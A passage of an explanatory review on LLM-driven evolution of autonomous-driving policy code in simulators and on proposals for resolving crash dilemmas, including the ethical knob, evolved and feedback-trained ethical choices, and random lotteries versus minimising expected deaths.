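The benefit of the pictures is clearer. One program evolved without them covered 100% of a track, but it ran wide on the final bend and needed a large correction to get back. This was clear in the picture but not reflected in the score. On a real road, the same mistake could put the car in the oncoming lane. Engineers can also reduce this problem by penalising every departure from the road, if they think of it beforehand.

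### A game between policies and streets

A fixed set of scenarios eventually becomes too easy to guide the search. In COvolve, Sygkounas and colleagues therefore evolved the traffic along with the driving policies, using GPT-5.2 to write both as Python code. The search was a two-player zero-sum game with the policy's success rate as the payoff. Policies were evolved to raise that rate and traffic to lower it.

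Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes several edited versions of the leading policy. The simulator runs them in the newest environment, and the best one joins an archive of policies.
2. Every archived policy drives in every archived environment, and an optimiser recalculates the mix with the best worst-case result, as described earlier.
3. The model writes several harder versions of the newest environment. The version in which the mix does worst joins the archive of environments.

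An invented example shows how the mix works. Suppose the archives contain two policies and two environments, with these success rates:

| | Busy junction | Parked cars blocking the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Policy 2 | 40% | 80% |

Used alone, Policy 1 succeeds only 20% of the time in its worst environment, and Policy 2 only 40%. If the car uses Policy 1 on 4 trips out of 11 and Policy 2 on the other 7, it succeeds about 58% of the time in both environments. No other mix has a better worst case. This mix is the policy side's half of a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. COvolve draws one policy at the start of each trip and uses it for the whole trip.

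The mix stops the search from discarding skills that the newest environment does not need. In the experiments, the latest policy often did worse in earlier environments, while the mix kept its performance there. The mix is less suitable for installing in a car, because 7 in 11 trips through the busy junction would use a policy that fails there 60% of the time. A single program that recognised the situation and switched between the two methods could succeed 90% of the time at the junction and 80% among the parked cars.

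### COvolve in simulated traffic

The driving experiments took place in CARLA's Town01, on a fixed loop with one lane in each direction. The policy controlled the steering, throttle and brake of a simulated Tesla Model 3, at up to 25 km/h. A trip failed if the car hit anything, ran a red light or took too long.

The simulator supplied the car's speed and position in its lane, the state of the nearest traffic light, and the distances and relative speeds of up to two cars ahead and two oncoming cars, so the policy did not have to interpret camera images. For pedestrians near the lane, the simulator also estimated when they would step into it. It supplied nothing about objects more than 35 metres ahead. That range is enough for stopping at 25 km/h, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second on the wet road described earlier would need 44 metres.

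The environments grew from light traffic to crowded streets. The language model added pedestrians who crossed more often, cars that tapped their brakes, parked vehicles that narrowed the lane and bursts of fast oncoming traffic. In response, the best policy learned to distinguish a parked car from one waiting in a queue. It passes a parked car only when the oncoming lane is clear, and stays to the left until it has fully passed.

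Sygkounas and colleagues then tested the policies in Town02, which has sharper turns, narrower lanes and more junctions. The mix succeeded in 71% of trips, the latest policy alone in 62%, and a mix that gave every policy an equal share in 13%. These are averages over two runs of the whole search, with 100 trips each, so the mix's 9-point lead over the latest policy is weak evidence that the mix is better. The low score of the equal mix suggests that many archived policies could barely drive in the new town.

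A failure rate of 29% would be unacceptable on a real road, although some of the failures may have been timeouts. Sygkounas and colleagues compared their policies with reinforcement learning only in mazes and a two-dimensional navigation game, not in CARLA, so the results do not show whether evolved code drives better than a trained network.

The experiment also excluded hazardous dilemmas. The instructions for writing environments required at least one feasible way to drive safely and prohibited traffic that forced a collision. The policy received no information about vehicles behind it, so it could not have responded to the motorcyclist in the scene with the child. A scrape counted the same as a collision that killed a pedestrian. To use COvolve for emergencies, engineers would need to add rear traffic to the inputs, score collisions by the harm they cause, and compare each policy with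 the best known result in the same environment.

### Rules for the code

COvolve's prompt allows exactly one structural change per edit. The model may add or remove one component, or change the logic of an existing one. This makes it easier to link a change in score to a particular edit. The limit can also block useful repairs that need two changes at once, such as storing a pedestrian's last position and using it when the pedestrian disappears behind a van.

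When its input is invalid, the policy must make a safe stop with straight steering, no throttle and some braking. This is a sensible default at 25 km/h in a simulated town, but on a motorway, stopping in a live lane because of one bad reading could cause a crash.

Finally, the prompt prohibits randomness within a policy, although COvolve uses randomness to choose between policies. Engineers can therefore replay a failure and get the same commands from the same policy, which helps them find the line of code that caused a crash.

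Language models don't always follow instructions, so software should check that the new code follows each rule before the simulation starts. It can compare the code with its parent, search for calls to random-number functions, and feed the program invalid readings to confirm that it brakes.

Guo and colleagues ran the generated programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which built-in Python functions a program can call, and gave the lowest possible score to any program that crashed or returned an invalid action. These measures protect the computer and prevent broken programs from spreading, but they do not make the policy safe on the road. A driving study should also limit how long each decision may take, because a program that calculates the right swerve too late cannot avoid the collision.

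### Driving research in late 2026

The most substantial recent driving results come from a related method that does not use a population. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined neural driving models with "skills", which are programs for tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle. Coding agents read records of earlier runs and revised the skills and the rules that coordinate them, but the neural networks stayed the same.

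The project produced three successive versions of the system and tested each on 36 CARLA routes that the agents had not used for revisions. Scores are out of 100 and combine route completion with penalties for infractions.

| Driving model | Alone | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 25 | 36 | 44 | 52 |
| SimLingo | 22 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

The first increase also reflects other additions, including a vision-language model that suggests driving tasks. The gains of 16 and 11 points between versions 1 and 3 therefore better measure what the code revisions achieved. With AutoMoT, the final system completed an average of 91% of each route, so most of the points it still lost were for infractions.

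On unused routes, the full system added 11 and 12 points on two benchmarks but only 0.3 on a third, where AutoMoT alone already scored 97.6. *AgentMoT* (2026) also revises driving skills after failures and reports the best results on two versions of a CARLA benchmark among models trained on the same expert's driving.

ROSE-Drive runs a vision-language model while the car drives, which sometimes causes delays. On a powerful graphics card, the slowest tenth of updates took at least 0.34 seconds with AutoMoT and 0.84 seconds with SimLingo. If braking were delayed by 0.84 seconds, a car travelling at 14 metres per second would cover almost 12 metres before it began to slow. The child in the earlier scene was only 13 metres away.

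MLES and COvolve avoid this problem because they use the language model only during the search. *EvoSignal* (2026) takes the same approach to traffic lights. Its selected program reduced waiting times by 17% to 49% compared with the best of 12 other controllers in each of five simulated scenarios.

None of these studies put an evolved program in control of a real car. Car Racing tests steering on an empty track. CARLA adds traffic and pedestrians, but COvolve's policies received exact positions and speeds that a real car would have to estimate. Huang and colleagues used simulated cameras and lidar, and say that real-world use requires further evaluation. In the closest test on real hardware, *MEMENTO* (2026), from the same university centre as COvolve, transferred an evolved program from simulation to a physical robot arm.

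### What the model already knows

Car Racing and the lander have been public benchmarks for about a decade, so language models were probably trained on many solutions to them. A good result may therefore come partly from memorization. When Hu, Tong and colleagues removed the starting program, GPT-4o-mini's score on the training tracks fell from 98 to 92, but the newer GPT-5-mini scored 100 with or without it. GPT-5-mini may be better at programming, or it may have memorized more solutions.

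The researchers also supplied their own knowledge. In the Car Racing prompt, they gave the exact colours of the track and grass and warned that the car could lose control if it accelerated while turning sharply. Including these hints is reasonable engineering, but it makes the comparison with a neural network that starts from random weights less informative.

Some evidence suggests that the search contributes more than recall. When Sygkounas and colleagues had the model write and edit policies for their hardest environments without first working through easier ones, it consistently failed. Another useful test is to compare the search with independent attempts by the same model, as Oved and colleagues did for scheduling programs.

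Prior knowledge can also bring hidden assumptions into a policy. A routine that passes parked cars on the left works in Germany but not in Britain, and a braking formula may be accurate only on dry roads. Engineers can look for such assumptions by testing the policy on mirrored maps, with different friction, and on road layouts that are not in any public benchmark.

### Comments that do not match the code

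Twenty graduate students in computer science reviewed programs from MLES. They said they could understand the code and found its detailed comments particularly helpful, but Hu, Tong and colleagues do not report testing whether the students had understood it correctly.

The best Car Racing program shows why such a test matters. A line commented "Curbs detection" searches the image for hues from 180 to 255. The image library numbers hues from 0 to 179, so the line cannot find a kerb, and nothing later in the program uses its result. Another comment describes a "gradual increase" in throttle on straights. The program adds 0.05 to the throttle but resets it to zero before every decision, so once the car is moving, the throttle on a straight stays at 5%.

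The car completed its tracks despite both errors, so they could not be detected from the score. Engineers can catch many such errors by deleting the relevant line and rerunning the tests, or by recording the value that the comment describes. If a comment describes the program slowing down for kerbs, the tests should include a kerb.

Long programs make this harder. The lander program has only 59 lines, and the longer search that produced it made the code shorter and better. Driving in traffic seems to need much more code, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe their final policies as "too extensive to analyze line by line".

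Readers may also have to understand a whole population of programs. Liang and colleagues showed eight engineers and researchers a search containing 50 programs, and many found the amount of information overwhelming. One of the study's co-authors, an experienced user of such systems, routinely pasted evolved code into ChatGPT to find out what it did. That can save time, but ChatGPT's explanation needs checking too.

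### Cost and repeatability

The 2,000 requests for Car Racing cost about $0.42. On one computer, the search took six and a half hours, compared with 33 hours for PPO. Part of that advantage came from running eight processes in parallel. The newer GPT-5-mini matched GPT-4o-mini's final score after 346 requests, so stronger models may reduce the searching needed, even if each request costs more.

Guo and colleagues found that requests to the model were the main expense for their lander, because its simulator needs so little computation. Simulating traffic can take much more. Testing ten policies in ten environments 100 times each takes 10,000 trips. If each trip took a minute, one simulator would need about a week, not counting the trips used to test rejected candidates.

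A search is difficult to repeat exactly because the language models' output is partly random and companies update or withdraw the models. In COvolve, each run also creates its own environments, so averaging success rates across runs would mix results from different tests. Sygkounas and colleagues therefore present one run in detail and a second in an appendix. More runs could be compared on a fixed set of test scenarios that no search has used.

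Teams should save the prompts, the model version, the simulator version and every program, including the failures. The finished policy is easier to reproduce than the search because it is ordinary code that gives the same output for the same inputs in the same order. Another team can run it on its own scenarios without access to the language model that wrote it.

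## Evolving the ethical choice itself

In the methods described so far, engineers decide how much each person's safety counts, and the search finds a policy to match. Some researchers have instead left that decision to the passenger, to an evolutionary search, or to people who judge the car's choices. The main question is how much the passenger's life should count compared with the lives of people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues left the weights in their planner open. They think road users should settle them by social consensus, but acknowledge that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different weights.

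### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control that the passenger sets before a trip. Its simplest form has three settings. The altruistic setting always sacrifices the passenger to save others, and the egoistic setting always sacrifices others to save the passenger. The impartial setting minimises deaths, with a preset default or a random choice if the number of deaths would be the same either way. A passenger could change the setting for a particular trip, for instance when travelling with a child.

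Three positions are enough only if the car knows who will die. To deal with risks, Contissa and colleagues make the knob continuous. Its position w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − w is the weight of a third party's. Suppose that swerving kills the passenger with probability p, while going straight kills one third party with probability q. The car compares the two weighted risks and swerves if

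wp < (1 − w)q

Adding wq to both sides gives w(p + q) < q, so the car swerves if

w < q ÷ (p + q)

In the main example by Contissa and colleagues, p is 0.5, q is 0.9 and the passenger has set the knob to 0.6. The weighted risks are 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If q drops to 0.7, the weighted risk of going straight falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

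| Risk to passenger if car swerves (p) | Risk to third party if it goes straight (q) | Car swerves if w is below | Equivalent ratio (q ÷ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 50 |

The last column shows the same rule more intuitively. In the third row, the car swerves unless the passenger's life counts at least ten times as much as the pedestrian's. Moving the knob from 0.5 to 0.6 raises that ratio from 1 to 1.5, but moving it from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it from 9 to 19. The second change makes the third row's car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. A real control should display the ratio, because few passengers would guess it from the knob's position.

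For groups, Contissa and colleagues multiply each weighted risk by the number of people who face it. With four passengers, two third parties and the risks in the first row, the threshold falls from 0.64 to 0.47. An impartial car then goes straight, because that would cause 1.8 expected deaths, while swerving would cause 2.0.

The formula also assumes that each action endangers only one side, which is not true of the earlier scene with the child, the motorcyclist and the van. There, the passenger's risk of severe injury is about 0% if the car brakes and 6% if it swerves, while the other people's risks add up to 12% and 7%. The car swerves if 6w + 7(1 − w) is less than 12(1 − w), or when w is below about 0.45. It therefore brakes if set to be impartial, but swerves if the passenger is slightly altruistic. That passenger accepts a risk for the child's sake but also imposes a 3% risk on the van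 driver, and no setting of the knob allows the first without the second.

### Who is responsible for the setting

Contissa and colleagues see legal advantages in letting the passenger choose. They consider three cases in which a car can stay on course or swerve:

- It kills several pedestrians or one passer-by.
- It kills one pedestrian or its own passenger.
- It kills several pedestrians or its own passenger.

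They think a human driver who stayed on course could avoid punishment in all three cases. In the passer-by case, the law may treat causing a death as worse than letting deaths happen. In the other two, the driver can plead necessity. This defence generally requires that there was a present danger of serious harm, that the person did not cause it and could not otherwise avoid it, and that the response was proportionate.

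A programmer is in a weaker position, because someone who writes "stay on course" months before the accident has chosen the outcome as deliberately as someone who writes "swerve". The programmer is also not in danger, and legal systems differ on whether necessity covers a person who causes one death to save someone else. According to Contissa and colleagues, no jurisdiction would accept programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger.

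The knob returns the choice to the passenger, whose own life is at stake, so the necessity defence may apply again. The passenger could still have to pay compensation, and insurers would probably charge more for a selfish setting. When the passenger is in no danger, the setting should make no difference and the car should minimise deaths.

The necessity argument can be challenged because the passenger sets the knob before any danger exists. Contissa and colleagues accept that this timing removes the distinction between acting and failing to act. A court might decide that it also removes the necessity defence.

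Proportionality is another obstacle. If the passenger's life counts 99 times as much as a stranger's, the car will kill the stranger to avoid a 2% risk of the passenger's death. Contissa and colleagues leave it to regulators and courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and would hold the manufacturer liable if the knob allowed an illegal setting. A manufacturer could cap the ratio at, say, four to one, but even that might be too high in Germany, where the ethics commission said that people who help create a risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

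### If everyone chooses self-protection

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed people about such choices in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015). Participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, even when they imagined riding in it with their own child. But Contissa and colleagues, citing the 2016 version of the study, report that participants preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers. Most also disapproved of requiring cars to minimise deaths.

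This is a problem because it leads to more deaths. In the dilemma with a 10% risk to the passenger or certain death for a pedestrian, if every knob is at 0.5, the cars swerve and one person dies in every ten such dilemmas on average. If every knob is at 0.95, someone dies every time. A person who is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian faces a 5% risk of death per dilemma in the first case and 50% in the second. Yet whatever other people do, each passenger can avoid the 10% risk by choosing 0.95. People who drive everywhere may even benefit when everyone is selfish, at the expense of people who walk.

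Gogoll and Müller, whose work Contissa and colleagues discuss, argue for a mandatory setting that minimises everyone's risk. Contissa and colleagues reply that people may refuse to use cars with such a setting and so lose the cars' other safety benefits. They also warn that if manufacturers choose the setting, competition will push them towards protecting the passenger, who is the customer. The calculation favours a common setting. Surveys about imaginary cars are weak evidence of whether such a setting would put buyers off.

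An alternative is to keep the choice but penalize selfishness. In lecture slides also called *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor describe a simulation based on the public goods game, a standard experiment in economics. Players secretly decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each token returns only half a token to its giver, so each player does better by keeping their tokens. But if all four contribute everything, they all double their tokens.

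The simulation ran 1,000 cars for 1,000 rounds, with each car's knob starting at a random position. In every round, each car faced an accident involving one passenger and one pedestrian, and knob positions changed with experience. Individual choices carried a cost, which could represent an insurance premium, a fine or a moral cost. When the cost was low, the population quickly became egoistic. A medium cost slowed this change, and a fairly high cost made the population altruistic. These results are preliminary, and the slides don't include values for the cost.

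In the example with the 10% risk, a passenger gains from the selfish setting if its cost per dilemma matters less to them than avoiding a 10% risk of death. An insurance premium works differently because people pay it whether or not a dilemma occurs. Suppose a passenger has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting this dilemma in a year. The selfish setting then reduces their annual risk of death by one in ten million, which is worth $1.16 at the US government's figure of $11.6 million for a statistical life. Even a small surcharge should therefore deter a passenger who calculates this way, though many people would probably pay it to protect their children.

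### Evolving the knob's position

In *A Genetic Approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) used neuroevolution to have cars learn the knob's setting in simulation. A genetic algorithm optimised a population of neural networks, which learned from collisions, to find a trade-off between passengers' ethical preferences and social values.

According to student notes on a lecture by Andrea Loreggia, one of the paper's authors (*Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*), each network represents one car and behaves randomly at first. It takes into account the number of pedestrians, how badly the people inside and outside the car might be hurt, and the moral attitude the passenger has selected. The knob's position then represents the car's own weighting of the lives on each side in that scene.

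The reward depends on what the rest of the population does. A car is rewarded for swerving when the average car would go straight, and penalized for going straight when the average car would swerve. This description comes from second-hand notes, so anyone repeating the experiment should take the exact formula and settings from the paper.

The choice of reward largely determines what ethics will evolve. Suppose, more simply, that a car loses 1 point if its passenger dies and s points if a third party dies. Its expected loss is p if it swerves and sq if it goes straight, so the best policy is to swerve whenever p is less than sq. That is the same as fixing the knob at

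w = 1 ÷ (1 + s)

If engineers set s to 1, a successful search will produce impartial cars, with w at 0.5. Setting s to 0.25 will give a w of 0.8, and setting it to 0.05 will give about 0.95. The search only recovers a value judgement the engineers have already made, so an altruistic population does not show that altruism is right, or that cars would become altruistic under a different reward.

Both parts of the rule in the notes favour swerving, so on their own they would reward a car for swerving even if this carried a 90% risk of killing the passenger and going straight carried only a 10% risk of killing a pedestrian. The full reward therefore has to include the risks or the passenger's interests. Because the reward is based on the average, the standard also shifts as the population changes. A car that swerves occasionally earns rewards among selfish cars, but no car can do better than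 average once they all always swerve.

Engineers who copy the design should also check that they do not count the same fact twice. Suppose the network detects three pedestrians and lowers w to 0.25, so that each pedestrian counts three times as much as the passenger. If the car then multiplies their risk by three because there are three of them, the group counts nine times as much as the passenger.

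For one passenger and one third party, the formula q ÷ (p + q) gives the exact threshold, so a network adds nothing. A network might help when the errors in the car's risk estimates depend on the scene, for instance if the car usually underestimates the danger to cyclists at night. Engineers can still check the network against the formula by trying many combinations of p and q and investigating every case in which the two decisions differ.

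Evolving the setting also weakens the legal argument for the knob, which depended on the passenger making the choice. If a network makes that choice, with the passenger's preference as only one input, responsibility seems to move back towards the manufacturer and the people who designed the reward.

### Evolved agents under rising danger

Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, studied what happens when the fitness function leaves out ethics. Their agents played a text adventure game that GPT-4o generated during play. In each scene, the agent chose one of four options, and GPT-4o determined which options were fatal and scored how ethical each one was. The scoring guidelines gave altruism 98 points out of 100 and selfishness 0.

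One agent was a neural network evolved with NEAT, which changes both a network's weights and its structure. After each block of 500 scenes, the search ran for 25 generations and the game became more dangerous. Fitness measured only how well a network predicted which options the player would survive.

The table gives the average ethics scores of the options, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Danger level (out of 10) | Options that led to survival | Options that led to death |
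|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Ethical options were usually safer at low danger but more often fatal at high danger. Waldner and Miikkulainen partly built in this pattern by telling GPT-4o that ethical choices should generally be harder to reconcile with survival as danger increased.

Fitness and ethics were almost uncorrelated among the evolved networks, with a correlation within about 0.03 of zero in all three rounds of evolution. Selection favoured neither ethical nor unethical networks, which is unsurprising because the fitness function did not distinguish between them.

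In a final test across danger levels, GPT-4o itself and a network trained with a statistical method called stochastic variational inference chose less ethical options as danger rose. The evolved agent showed a similar decline, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and the reported figures imply that it rests on only three data points. Waldner and Miikkulainen conclude that all three agents sacrificed ethics for survival, but the evidence is too weak to support this for the evolved agent.

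In the game, which did not involve driving, the agents were trying to save themselves. The closest equivalent in a car is a fitness function that counts only harm to the passenger. In ordinary traffic, a policy evolved this way may look safe for everybody, because braking early protects pedestrians as well as the passenger. The problem would appear only when pedestrians' safety conflicted with the passenger's, so the tests need to include many such cases. A more direct remedy is to count harm to other people in the fitness function. Waldner and Miikkulainen suggest rewarding ethical behaviour in future experiments.

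### Learning the choice from human feedback

Engineers can also try to use people's judgements to train a system to make the ethical choice. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Their system takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

They wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each was a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each possible path. Two college students with no training in ethics compared pairs of simulated choices and picked the more ethical one. A reward model learned to give each choice a score R, so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B was

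1 ÷ (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. This learned score made up 70% of the policy's reward, and a basic safety score made up the other 30%.

Mbrice and colleagues then checked how often the policy chose the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. With human feedback, it did so in 42.5% of the test scenarios, or 17 out of 40. Without feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures probably come from different measurements, because 90.3% isn't a possible score on 40 scenarios (36 correct would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%). The policy without feedback also had an easier task, because its reward came directly from the simulated environment and not from people who might disagree with the rule.

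Mbrice and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the raters, who they say preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to actively redirecting harm. But in a caption in the same paper, they attribute it to the reward model overfitting to noise in the raters' answers. Overfitting better explains why the policy trained on feedback never swerved left, although this was the correct action in half of the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice does not explain why it would swerve right but never left, unless the scenarios put the sacrifice on the right.

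Researchers could distinguish the explanations by counting how often the raters chose the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. If they usually chose it, the training is at fault; otherwise, the policy may have learned their preferences correctly. Mbrice and colleagues don't report this count, but they acknowledge that two raters can't represent people in general.

Mbrice and colleagues also trained a version on what they call a Kantian rule, under which the correct action was to stay on course in all 200 scenarios. The policy learned this reliably, but a program that ignored its inputs would have learned it too. They present the experiment only as a check that the training software worked.

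A larger group of raters would reduce the noise. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from 1.3 million Moral Machine participants. Their system learns a model of people's preferences and combines those preferences in a kind of vote when given a new dilemma.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues against the voting system that people may base their answers on personal desires or prejudices instead of values such as equality and justice, and that adding voters does not remove a prejudice most of them share. It also points out that Noothigattu and colleagues claim only that their system can make "credible" decisions, which is weaker than claiming that the decisions are ethical.

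## Adding random variation, and what it costs in predictability

If people can't agree on whom a car should protect, one response is to have it choose at random. Randomness can also be introduced much earlier, during the search for a driving policy or when an operator installs the software. The case for using it depends on the stage.

| Design | Where chance enters | Same car in the same scene twice |
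|---|---|---|
| Several policies from separate searches or from one search for variety | During development | Same action |
| Different policies across a fleet | When the operator assigns a policy to each car | Same action, though another car may act differently |
| One policy that draws lots in an emergency | At the moment of decision | Possibly a different action |

COvolve's combined policies, which draw one policy per trip, fall between the last two rows.

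### Searching for variety

Some variety is unplanned. *Application of Neuroevolution in Autonomous Cars* (2020) reports that in some simulations the evolved cars kept to one side of the lane "through sheer randomness". But repeating a search does not guarantee different policies. The ten pole-balancing runs by Hein and colleagues produced very similar formulas.

Quality-diversity search looks for variety deliberately. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. Engineers choose a score and a few features of behaviour, then divide the range of each feature into bands to form a grid. For emergencies, the features could be how hard the car is braking and how hard it is accelerating sideways half a second after the hazard appears. Four bands for each, from 0 to 8 metres per second squared, give 16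 cells. The search then works as follows:

1. Generate random policies, simulate them and put each into the cell that matches its behaviour. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and create an offspring from its policy by mutation, crossover or both.
3. Simulate the offspring and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores better than the current occupant.
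4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the computing budget runs out.

In the scene with the child, a policy that brakes in a straight line has a total harm of 12. Suppose an offspring brakes at 4.8 and accelerates sideways at 6.4, with a total harm of 13. An ordinary search might discard this offspring, but MAP-Elites stores it if its cell is empty. Only a better policy with similar braking and swerving can replace it.

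Some cells stay empty because the search fails to find a suitable policy, and others because no such policy can exist. A policy in the cell for the hardest braking and hardest swerving would need a combined acceleration of at least 8.5, but the tyres in the example allow only 8.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), MAP-Elites filled 68% of a map of walking styles for a simulated six-legged robot after a million tests, while random sampling filled 38%. A million driving tests at one second each would take one processor about 12 days, or nearly a year if each policy faced 30 scenarios. Each cell in the map keeps the policy with the highest score, which may be partly luck, so engineers should retest the stored policies on fresh scenarios.

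When the robot was damaged, it could switch to a stored walking style that still worked, according to *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017). *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to agents that can switch to another policy from an archive when they get stuck on a task.

A car with weak brakes could likewise switch to a policy that relies more on steering. It could not try several policies with a child 13 metres ahead, so engineers would have to decide in advance which policy the car should use for each fault.

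Varied policies are also useful as simulated traffic. *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained driving policies that are skilled but behave differently at intersections. A policy evolved among them has to cope with several driving styles. Because the variety exists only in simulation, people on real roads don't have to deal with it.

### The case for drawing lots

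In Orange's interview *Randomness*, the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum argues for random choice. Grinbaum believes that no ranking of lives will ever be ethically flawless and that technology will always do some harm. He wants good and bad to remain purely human concepts, and a car that chooses at random makes no moral judgement about the people in front of it. Grinbaum thinks the choice needs only to appear random, provided that users trust the procedure. The interviewer, Frédéric Serval, wonders whether this means asking users to have faith in a machine that only simulates chance.

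A more basic objection is that someone still has to decide when the car chooses at random, between which actions and with what odds. An article in Vice lists random choice as one of seven possible rules for a dilemma and concludes that none of them is free of values. This seems right, because tossing a fair coin to choose between harming one person and harming five treats the difference in numbers as irrelevant, which is a moral position.

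Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives more practical arguments for choosing at random. Designers can first exclude illegal and immoral actions, and a random draw among the rest cannot favour anyone because of race or sex. The draw also relieves individuals of responsibility for the choice and makes the car harder to exploit.

The argument about bias is weak, because a fixed rule that ignores race and sex has the same advantage. The argument about responsibility is doubtful too, because an engineer who programs a coin toss has still chosen the odds in advance.

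Rafiee also reports a survey of Australians. *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same survey, which 516 adults completed online between August and October 2021. Participants read six dilemmas, each with a note on the legal position. For each one, they could choose a fixed outcome or let the car draw lots with equal odds. The percentages below are calculated from the number of participants left after the researchers removed those who chose the draw.

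| Dilemma | Chose the draw | Most popular fixed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail: passenger or bystander dies | 55% | Passenger dies (30%) |
| Five people crossing illegally, or one cyclist | 54% | Car hits those crossing (27%) |
| Fallen pallet: passenger dies, rider without helmet dies, or rider with helmet is badly injured | 37% | Rider with helmet is injured (42%) |
| Pedestrian crossing illegally, or motorcyclist following too closely | 47% | Car brakes and motorcyclist dies (44%) |
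| Five passengers, or five people crossing legally | 56% | No clear preference |
| Three passengers, or one person crossing legally | 58% | No clear preference |

The draw was the most popular option in every dilemma except the one where the car could avoid killing anyone. In the case most like the scene with the child and the motorcyclist, only 14 more people chose the draw than the next most popular option.

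Some participants may have chosen the draw to avoid deciding. The researchers also called it an "Objective Decision System", a name that could make it more attractive to anyone who saw it. In the failed-brakes case, 62% of people with a high school education chose the draw, compared with 40% of those with a postgraduate degree.

Rafiee's proposed policy uses chance far less than these answers suggest. The car should prefer injury to death, confine harm to the people responsible for the danger, and avoid actively killing anyone. It draws lots only if those principles don't settle the choice. Rafiee applies the policy to all six dilemmas and never needs to draw lots. In the last dilemma, the car drives its three passengers into a tree to save one pedestrian, although most participants had chosen to leave the decision to chance.

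Other experiments found less support for choosing at random when one option would clearly save more people. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 people in the United States about an empty car that must kill either one bystander or two. About 68% wanted it to kill one, and 31% preferred a coin toss.

In their German laboratory, 50 people decided whether one or two other participants would lose money they had just earned. Of the 50, 46% chose the draw and 48% chose to harm one person. They knew they would learn the result, so they could not use the draw to avoid finding out whom they had harmed. Half of a separate group of 72 rated the draw as the most moral choice. Many people evidently see a lottery as fair, but in the car case most wanted fewer deaths.

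### Saving five people or one

Suppose a car will certainly kill either five people or one, and has no other option.

| Rule | Each of the five survives | The single person survives | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the five | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 83% | 17% | 1.67 |

The weighted lottery amounts to picking one of the six people at random and saving that person's group. The group of five is therefore saved five times out of six, and the average number of deaths is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5, or about 1.67. Rafiee and colleagues note that the legal scholar Ivó Coca-Vila sees no obligation to weight the odds by group size. In a choice between saving two pedestrians and saving one motorcyclist, Coca-Vila favours equal odds over giving the pedestrians a two-thirds chance.

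If the car saves the five with probability p, the average number of deaths is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

This falls steadily as p rises, so it is lowest when p is 1 and the car does not randomise at all. The same is true with more actions. If action i has an expected harm of hᵢ and the car chooses it with probability pᵢ, the expected harm of the lottery is

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

This is a weighted average, and an average can't be lower than its smallest value. In a single decision with fixed probabilities, a lottery can therefore at best match the least harmful action, and only when every action it might draw is tied for least harmful. In the scene with the child, braking scores 12 and swerving 13, so choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of 12.5.

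The result holds even when these estimates are uncertain. Engineers can average each action's harm over the values they consider plausible, and the action with the lower average is still the better choice.

A manufacturer also has to think about more than one accident. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) discusses a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving people at another accident. If three people are at the second accident, a cautious planner might prefer the certain rescue for a single call. Over 100 such calls, always taking the gamble would save about 150 people, and almost never fewer than the 100 that the certain rescues would save.

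Across a fleet, a lottery is almost certain to cause more deaths than always saving the larger group, although chance determines who dies in each accident. In 100 dilemmas with five people on one side and one on the other, 100 people die if the cars always save the five, about 167 die under the weighted lottery, and about 300 die if the cars flip a coin.

### Fairness, coordination and adversaries

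Always saving the larger group minimizes expected deaths, but it gives a person who is alone no chance of survival. This objection is weaker if people do not know which position they will be in. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a reason to prefer always saving the five, because their risk of death is then 17%, compared with 28% under the weighted lottery and 50% under the coin toss.

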